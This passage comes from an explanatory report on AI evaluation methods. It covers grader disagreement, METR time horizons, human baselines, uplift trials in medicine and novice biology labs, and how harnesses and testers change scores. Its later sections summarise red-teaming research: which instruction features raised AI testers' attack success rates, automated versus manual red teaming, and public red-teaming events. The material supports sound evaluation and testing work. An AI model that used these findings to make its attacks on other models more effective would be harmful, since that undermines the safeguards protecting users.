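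The rubric itself may also be unclear. If it requires the model to "ask about the deposit", the advisers may disagree about an answer that mentions deposits in a long list of things to check. The evaluator should then rewrite the rule and have both advisers regrade the affected answers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the difference between an unclear rule and a misunderstood task. Some annotators had judged a whole conversation instead of only the model's reply, so the instructions needed to be clearer. Others had marked a reply as unsafe because it deflected a harmful request without refusing it. The safety policy didn't specify whether deflection was enough, so the policy needed changing.

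Evaluators can often find out why graders disagree by having them re-mark some answers several weeks later, without seeing their first marks. Graders who contradict themselves are probably making errors or have no settled view. Those who repeat their marks can exchange reasons, then grade again under a more specific rubric. If they now agree, the old rubric was probably unclear. If they can apply the new rubric but one of them thinks it is wrong, they hold different standards.

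The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries could be a good test of this. The rubric could replace the single mark from 1 to 5 with two yes-or-no questions, whether the reply tells the user that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both answers for nearly every reply. They would still disagree about whether the AI reminder should be compulsory, but the organisation publishing the score could decide that openly, and readers who disagreed could recalculate the result.

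## How much depends on the people the model is compared with or used by?

Many evaluations compare a model with people who attempt the same tasks, and some test people while they use the model. These people can change the result, as graders can. METR found that software contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a model's apparent ability depends heavily on whose time it is compared with. In a medical trial, members of the public who consulted language models did much worse than the same models did alone.

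### From human times to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to software projects lasting many hours. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

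METR collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Its own staff timed the tasks that take seconds, and outside contractors with about five years' relevant experience timed most of the others. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

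probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, so the model has an even chance of success when *t* equals *h*. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Dividing every *t* by five and *h* by five leaves the difference between the two logarithms unchanged, so the curve fits the model's results exactly as well as before. Suppose a contractor needs five hours for a task that takes a maintainer one hour, and the same ratio holds for every task. A model with a five-hour horizon in contractor time then has a one-hour horizon in maintainer time, although it has passed and failed the same tasks. (Retiming a single task out of 170 would barely change the horizon.)

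Multiplying all the human times by the same factor would change when models reach a given time horizon, but not how fast horizons grow. A fivefold change is about 2.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate a fivefold change would move the dates by about 16 months. At the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated for models since 2024, it would move them by about seven months.

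### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues measured the gap between contractors and maintainers in a small experiment on real problems from one of METR's code repositories. They have times from both groups for only four problems.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
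| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's solution to issue 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so finishing the job would have taken longer than 113 minutes. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the problem.

Three models from 2024 also attempted the issues, and contractors' times predicted their success better than maintainers' times did. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but no model fully completed it in about 30 attempts. Those failures would be surprising for a five-minute task, but much less so for one that takes an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone new to a project. However, contractors often didn't know the project's tools,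 while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the code.

The gap in the table may be better described as a roughly constant amount of extra time than as "5 to 18 times". The ratio varies a lot, but contractors always took between one hour and about an hour and a half longer, possibly because they had to learn an unfamiliar project. If so, a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take a contractor about five and a half, while a fivefold ratio would make it twenty. One issue took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a good check, but METR has no contractor time for it.

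A fixed delay would also change the growth rate. With a delay of 80 minutes, a model whose horizon rose from 90 minutes to nine hours in contractor time would have gone from 10 minutes to 7 hours 40 minutes in maintainer time, a 46-fold increase instead of a sixfold one. Four issues are too few to show that the delay is fixed, and METR designed the tasks in its main suite to need little background, so the gap should be smaller there. The contractors' skill could also have the opposite effect, since Kwa and colleagues think they were probably better than the average software engineer.

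Official accounts of AI progress now use human completion times too. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes coding agents by how long a programmer would need for the same work. Within a year, the longest tasks that agents could reliably finish went from ones that would take a programmer less than ten minutes to ones that would take around thirty. A manager who assumed these longer tasks would also take the firm's own engineers half an hour could overestimate how much of their time an agent would save.

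### Failed attempts and estimated times

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long tasks take people, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. For example, if four contractors try a task, two finish in three and five hours, and two give up after eight, the geometric mean of the successes is 3.9 hours. Counting each failure as eight hours, the least time those contractors could have needed, gives 5.6 hours. People succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at many of the longer tasks, so the effect is probably largest there, and METR may have underestimated the best models.

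METR excluded failures because it paid contractors bonuses for success and speed, so they could earn more by giving up early and moving to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the contractors in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. Taken literally, it would mean that o3 had already overtaken the professionals METR used to time the tasks.

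The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates a different kind of horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, based on where the model's success rate crosses that of METR's contractors. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. A measure that can change this much is of little use for describing one model. The post's estimate of when models reach human level moves only from early to late 2026.

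METR has measured few human times for its longest tasks. It expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, and 31 of them should take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate. Nobody had completed the task under METR's formal conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor says they reported honestly but is uneasy about the incentive. This is one person's account of one task, and any bias from the incentive would raise the estimate, the opposite of the effect of leaving out failures.

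Random errors in these times have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Systematic errors in the long tasks are more serious for recent models. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors acknowledges that such errors could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The author stands by the slope of the trend but doesn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

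### Choosing people for a human baseline

Most human baselines record scores instead of times, but their makers must also choose whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This sample would suit a claim that a model can do what people in general can do, but not *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments. *SciPredict* recruited a separate group of scientists, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, and matched each to questions in their own subfield. Without this matching, a chemist's wrong guesses about cell biology would have lowered the "expert" score.

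*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses a higher human baseline. Its organisers recruited 24 specialists and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing power as the model, and the best attempt became the baseline. Taking the best attempt raises the baseline even if nobody works any better. If a model and two experts are equally good, each will do best on about a third of the tasks, so the better of the two expert attempts will beat the model's on about two-thirds of them. A model can therefore score below the expert baseline even if it is as good as the average expert.

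Readers can account for such choices only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Evaluators should also justify comparing a model's average with the best human result. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference.

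Many evaluations fall short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found evaluations that used small or convenient samples, tested people and models on different items, or left out estimates of uncertainty. The 2026 paper proposes replacing "human-level" with scales that show what proportion of the world's population could succeed at a given level of difficulty. That would be much more informative than comparing a model with an unspecified "human". But the method uses a language model to extrapolate from the people tested to everyone else, so the scales' accuracy depends on how well the language model estimates the rest of the population's performance.

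### Measuring what a model adds

A baseline shows how a model compares with people, but not whether people do better when they use it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend that uplift studies test people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. They focus on harmful uses, but the same design works for medical or legal advice. Their uplift ratio is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. To find out whether people and the model do better together than either does alone, they divide instead by the performance of whichever did better alone.

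The choice of participants limits how large the uplift ratio can be. A perfect assistant can raise the ratio only to 1.25 for experts who succeed 80% of the time without help, but to 20 for novices who succeed 5% of the time. If no novice succeeds alone, even one success with the model makes the ratio infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model had enabled something new. But in a small study, one lucky participant could trigger it, so the number of successes matters as much as the ratio.

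### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The groups resembled the national population, and each produced 600 answers.

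Each participant received one or two of ten descriptions of medical problems and imagined being the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, on average, and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it did so in a little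 under half of cases and that the uplift ratio was about 0.7.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, down from 95% when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. More information was lost afterwards, since about half of the people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition didn't include one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other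 to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost in the conversation. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The figures for choosing the right action don't have this problem, and they show a gap of about 12 points. The trial also used invented cases, so nobody was ill or frightened, and it took place between August and October 2024. Developers have since released far better models. A newer model might ask for the missing details, but another exam score wouldn't show whether it did.

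Bean, Payne and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the conditions in their test cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching case. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They did poorly on different cases than real people did, and their results on choosing an action only weakly predicted real people's results. Many agent tests now use a language model to play the customer, and these findings are a reason to check such tests against real customers before relying on them.

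The medical trial's results also cast doubt on a shortcut that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. Because trials with people can take months, they propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. The medical trial covered just three models, too few to rule this out. But exam scores were largely uncorrelated with what users achieved, so anyone who wants to use the shortcut should first show that it can predict the results of completed trials.

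### Novices in a biology laboratory

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most public studies had tested written plans or the ability to find information rather than practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a physical laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and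 OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant on any individual task either, though the group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

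The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. But a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should look for, seems unlikely for these people and models.

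Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%. They also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Language models probably helped people get further through the tasks, but the trial doesn't show that they helped people finish them.

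Participants who used a model more weren't more successful at growing cells, and those with and without models both rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Between week two and the final week, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. That would help explain why models that beat experts on biology tests helped beginners so little, but the trial can't confirm it because no experts took part.

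The models dated from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. Later models, better tools or more practised users could produce a larger effect. Most participants were undergraduates, and the laboratory was already equipped, so the trial also doesn't show what a determined group could do from scratch.

### When to test lay people and when to test experts

The right people to test are those whom the final claim is about.

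| Claim | People to test |
|---|---|
| A model can replace a firm's own engineer | Engineers who know the firm's code |
| A model can replace a newly hired contractor | Contractors who have never seen the code |
| A model can do what most adults can do | A representative sample of adults |
| A chatbot gives the public useful medical advice | Members of the public, with and without the chatbot |
| A model won't help beginners do something dangerous | Beginners, with as much training and time as a determined one would have |
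| A model makes specialists more productive | Specialists, with and without the model |

Lay participants are the right sample when the product is for the public, when the danger comes from beginners, or when the claim is about people in general. If a model might replace or assist experts, the sample should be experts. An expert can't stand in for a lay user when testing medical advice, for example, because the expert knows which symptoms matter and will mention them without being asked. Lay participants are a poor baseline for a specialist's job because almost any model would look good by comparison.

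Tests on lay people still need experts. Seven doctors wrote the medical cases and set the answers for the Oxford trial, and Hong and colleagues consulted experts in biosecurity and virology on the design of theirs. Some questions also require testing both groups as users. For example, a trial could randomly give the same model to half of a group of novices and half of a group of trained biologists. If Hong and colleagues are right that novices fail because they can't spot a model's mistakes, the uplift should be larger among the biologists on tasks that are hard for both groups.

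A charity that wants to offer the tenancy model directly to tenants should recruit tenants, give half of them the model and leave the rest to find advice as they normally would. Housing advisers would write the cases and judge the outcomes. If the charity wants to know whether the model could take over some of the advisers' work, the advisers should also handle the same 100 conversations, because the model passed 55 and nobody knows yet how many an adviser would pass.

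## How much depends on who runs and probes the model?

Suppose a one-line instruction to ask questions first raises the tenancy model's result in the advisers' conversations from 55 to 80. Nobody has retrained the model, so it could have reached 80 from the start, but the advisers' original set-up didn't show this. The 55 is still the relevant result for a charity that plans to send tenants to the model as it stands, while the 80 is relevant to one that can write its own instructions.

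A model that succeeds at a task can do it, barring a lucky guess or a leaked answer, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, other tools or more attempts. A capability score is therefore usually a lower bound on the model's ability, and an unskilled or hurried tester may score a model far below its real ability. Scores can also be too high, for example if testers fit their prompts to the test.

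*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) account of roughly its first year of testing, lists five ways to get more out of a model: write better prompts, adjust its settings, train it further, get round its safeguards, or give it a better harness. The institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that it came close to what a determined user might achieve. It also described testing in tiers, where quick automated tests take a few days and only worrying or surprising results lead to weeks of manual work and expert red teaming. The institute didn't know how often the quick tests would miss something. If a weak prompt hides an ability in those tests, the experts who could have found it may never test the model.

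### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

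The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. It lets the model carry forward notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The higher score comes from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can keep using it.

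| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning ARC Prize let the model do. With both at the "max" setting, the gap shrinks only from 37 points to 36, so the harness accounts for nearly all of it. The amount of reasoning greatly affected scores on the standard harness but hardly changed them on the other. This is probably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work out the game again at each move, so it does better if it can think longer each time. That doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

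In July, OpenAI had already complained about the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. It benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its claim that these settings matter.

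According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize treats the standard score as the comparable one because it doesn't depend on the quality of each developer's extra software. It also believes that a future system with general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the minimal interface.

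Identical conditions can still disadvantage some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything important in its notes. The 62.7% is therefore suitable for comparing models under one set of conditions, but it is a poor estimate of what Astra can do. The 99.9% is a much better estimate, but comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would confuse differences between the models with differences between their harnesses. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores in future. If it does so for several leading models, readers will be able to see whether the choice of harness changes their ranking.

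The Provider Adapter may also give the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their own thinking from one move to the next. On that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calculated the median only from members of the public who completed the level.

Many readers saw a misleading comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points, a very large improvement but much less than the 92-point gap between the headline scores.

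### When national institutes test the same model

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, one organisation deliberately ran a model in two ways. Separate teams can also get different results when they try to run the same test. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and published the results in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

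On the GSM8K word problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. They then shared their code and read the model's replies together. The differences came from how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After the Singaporean team corrected its run, its score rose to 96.2%, which lowered the model's apparent error rate from about 10% to about 4%.

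On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |

The gap arose because the American team had put more work into getting a good score. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging couldn't remove it. Since the American team changed the instructions and the reasoning together, it's impossible to tell from the results which helped more. If another model scored 80 when the American team tested it, a reader could rank it above Llama using the British figure for Llama, but below Llama using the American one.

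A later exercise is a reason not to assume that every setting matters this much. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking exercises, first with matching set-ups and then with different settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that most changes had no substantial effect. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process per attempt produced almost no additional successes. When the testers took away the tool for running Python code, the models usually found another way to run it. Only temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, had a significant effect, and only on one of the two models. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary, names the other model, probably by mistake.)

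UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had limited statistical power, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. On the easier set, one model solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original prompt and about 62% to 63% with two alternatives, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts overall. Faults in the test computers also affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low for a reason unrelated to these settings.

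These results are compatible with the large effect in ARC-AGI-3. A model can easily replace a missing Python tool if it can still type commands, but it can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted. The models in the joint exercise were also weak, solving only about one in ten of the harder tasks, so they may have had little use for extra resources. A setting that made no difference to one model may still matter for its successor.

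There is little evidence on how much the choice of institute matters. The pilot is the clearest comparison, but it covered one model, and only two of its three tests had results from all three institutes, which thought both tests were probably already too easy. In the hacking exercise, the teams matched their set-ups and then divided the variations among themselves, so it is better evidence about settings than about institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

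Adan and colleagues also recorded what each institute did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the last exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. The published reports therefore can't show whether Kenyan testers would have got better performance from the models on those ten tasks than Singapore did. Letting both institutes run the same tasks, with separate prompts and harnesses, would be an easy way to find out.

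### How instructions steer a red team

Red teamers decide for themselves what to try, whereas benchmark testers have a fixed list of tasks, so instructions may have more influence on what red teamers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions and the conditions around them vary. Some organisers only ask testers to make the model behave badly, while others name one risk and define it in detail. Time limits range from half an hour to two weeks, and testers range from lay participants to licensed professionals.

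The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models as the testers. They took instructions from five real exercises with human red teamers and had a language model rewrite each set to cover three kinds of harm, to a person's autonomy, body or mind. For each kind, they wrote a general version, an intermediate one and one that named a specific harm. This produced 45 sets. With each set, the same model made 100 attempts against each of five target models, including itself, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A separate model judged the 20,812 usable results.

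| Property of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: general / intermediate / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Worked examples: without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the tester draw on its existing knowledge and long ones give it enough material to build on, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. They think an example gives the tester something to imitate, whereas a formal definition may lead it to refuse.

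The effect of specificity differed across the three kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. For autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with general instructions to 15.3% with specific ones, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with general instructions to 16.0% with intermediate ones, then rose to 22.7% with specific ones. But the specific instructions named only one harm of each kind, so the rise could be due to the particular psychological harm the researchers chose rather than to specificity.

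The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers measured these properties in the rewritten instructions rather than varying them directly. Whether a set had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from. Judging by the averages, two of the five had examples and two had definitions. Any other feature of those texts could explain the differences, and making 20,812 attempts doesn't solve this problem when there are only five texts. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this. They found the same main patterns when they used a more advanced model as the tester, and again when they used it as the target, but the instructions still came from the same five texts.

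Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the model under test affected success. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21%. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%. They conclude that choices in the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. That conclusion depends on counting the kind of harm as part of the instructions, but a team that looks for psychological harm instead of physical harm is arguably running a different test. The comparison also covers only five models, and the choice of model might matter more across a wider range.

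A red-team report may therefore list few failures of a given kind because the instructions didn't steer testers towards them. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them if the full text could help someone misuse a model.

The experiment can't show how much a red team's results depend on who its members are. All the testers were AI models, and the researchers kept the testers' expertise fixed to isolate the effect of the instructions. A nurse might ignore a poor example that a model would copy, or know from her work what a vague instruction means. Feffer and colleagues say simulations like theirs can't replace studies with people.

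### Experts, lay people and machines

*Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for testing AI's effects in real life, distinguishes expert red teaming, in which specialists in attacking systems or in the relevant subject look for deep-seated faults, from public red teaming, which complements it by covering a wider range of risks. This division of labour is plausible, but a limited search found no study that compared what experts and lay people found when given the same model, instructions and time. The DICES study compared how experts and a crowd judged conversations, but people who are good at recognising a harmful reply may not be good at provoking one.

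Comparing the groups directly would require knowing which failures each found, as well as how many. Suppose ten security specialists find 40 distinct failures and ten tenants find 15. If the specialists also found all 15, the organiser could have left the tenants out. If the specialists found only three of them, the tenants contributed 12 failures that the specialists missed.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, give reasons to expect such differences. They interviewed 22 practitioners who make or use collections of red-teaming prompts, and found that people's disciplines influenced whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as classification. The researchers argue that a red team partly decides what counts as harm when it chooses its prompts, categories, measures of success and collaborators. Red teaming comes from military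 and computer security, where the threat is an enemy, so its practitioners tend to overlook who is using a model, in what situation, and how a conversation develops. For example, the tenant who doesn't mention her deposit isn't attacking the model, but she could lose her home because of its answer.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues therefore want experts in the relevant field to help define harm, and testers to pay more attention to the setting in which people use a model. Their interviews are good evidence of how practitioners think about their work. But the researchers didn't compare the output of different teams, so the interviews can't show how many more harms a broader team would find.

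The main argument for automation is that it allows many more attempts. Human experts take time, and UK AISI noted in its early account that they usually test each scenario only once. If a failure occurs in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, but 50 independent attempts will all miss it only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Models often behave this inconsistently. In the institutes' hacking exercise, one model solved 39 of the 79 easier tasks on some of its ten attempts but not others, and the second model did the same on 45.

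*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts on the same challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most challenges, especially those that required systematic search, though manual attempts sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. If participants chose their own approach, some of the advantage may have come from more skilled people choosing to automate. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to automate red teaming, which had some success against every model it trained against.

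A higher success rate on set challenges doesn't show that an automated tool could devise those challenges itself. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), concluded that automation helps cover more of the possible risks but that people remain crucial. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, so people still have to judge whether the methods work. It also warns that automation could limit red teamers' chances to develop their skills. A company that automates all the routine attempts may later have few people who can tell when the software is testing for the wrong risks.

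## How can people outside the field take part in testing?

Organisers can give people from outside AI research very different amounts of control over testing. A tenant might only mark a model's replies as helpful or unhelpful, or might help decide whether to test housing advice at all. The table orders the main methods by how much participants decide.

| Method | What participants decide | What organisers have already decided | In the tenancy example |
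|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Whether an answer is good or harmful | The answers and the scale | Tenants mark replies as helpful or not |
| Probing a model | What to type | The model and, usually, which failures count | Tenants try to draw out bad advice on eviction |
| Writing items | The questions and the right answers | The ability and the format | Tenants write cases from their own disputes |
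| Defining the construct | What counts as good behaviour | How a definition becomes a score | Tenants say that good advice includes asking about missing facts |
| Choosing what is tested | Which problems deserve a test | The budget | Tenants ask for a test of eviction advice instead of statute knowledge |

One exercise can combine several of these methods. More control doesn't guarantee better findings, since a group could pick an important topic but write poor questions about it.

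### Rating answers

Raters have the least control because they see only the answers that organisers show them, but they can notice things that specialists miss. In the DICES study, roughly 14 of the 350 conversations drew objections from the crowd but not from Google's experts. Finding them took about 43,000 ratings, though a much smaller crowd might have caught most. The study doesn't show that the crowd was right about those conversations.

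The US standards institute NIST collected both lay and expert judgements in its 2024 pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing AI's risks and effects. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST assessed them by annotating the conversations and giving the testers questionnaires. NIST (2025) then combined the expert annotators' judgements with the testers' perceptions. Both are useful because they can conflict. For example, a tester might like a meal plan that an annotator knows is unsafe, or find a reply useless even though it breaks no rule.

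### Public red teaming

A 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker convention, set the precedent for public red teaming of language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that followed in 2024. Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, organised all three with public bodies, and several of the paper's authors worked for the organisers.

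| | NIST pilot | CAMLIS, a security conference | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Online, September–October | In person, 24–26 October | In person in November, online in December |
| Participants | 457 adult US residents | A team from the pilot's 30 top scorers | More than 50 people from nine countries, then more than 300 from seven |
| Systems | Three language models | Office software from four owners | Four language models |
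| Task | Produce harmful food advice, faulty travel plans or film and TV spoilers | Produce failures in six categories of risk | Draw out stereotypes about social groups in participants' own countries |

Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises can deliver "meaningful results". Their paper is a short summary of a conference presentation, and it doesn't report how many attacks succeeded or describe any fault that participants found. They promise to discuss each exercise's weaknesses but name no specific failure. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the 457 volunteers found anything that specialists would have missed, or how much the testing cost.

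The design of the NIST pilot also restricted what outsiders could add. NIST told volunteers that it needed their insights to improve AI "for people just like you", but it had already chosen which limits they had to get the applications to violate. Someone with a severe allergy might think of dangerous meal requests that an engineer wouldn't. But if she noticed that the meal planner was useless to people on a tight budget, her finding would fall outside the task.

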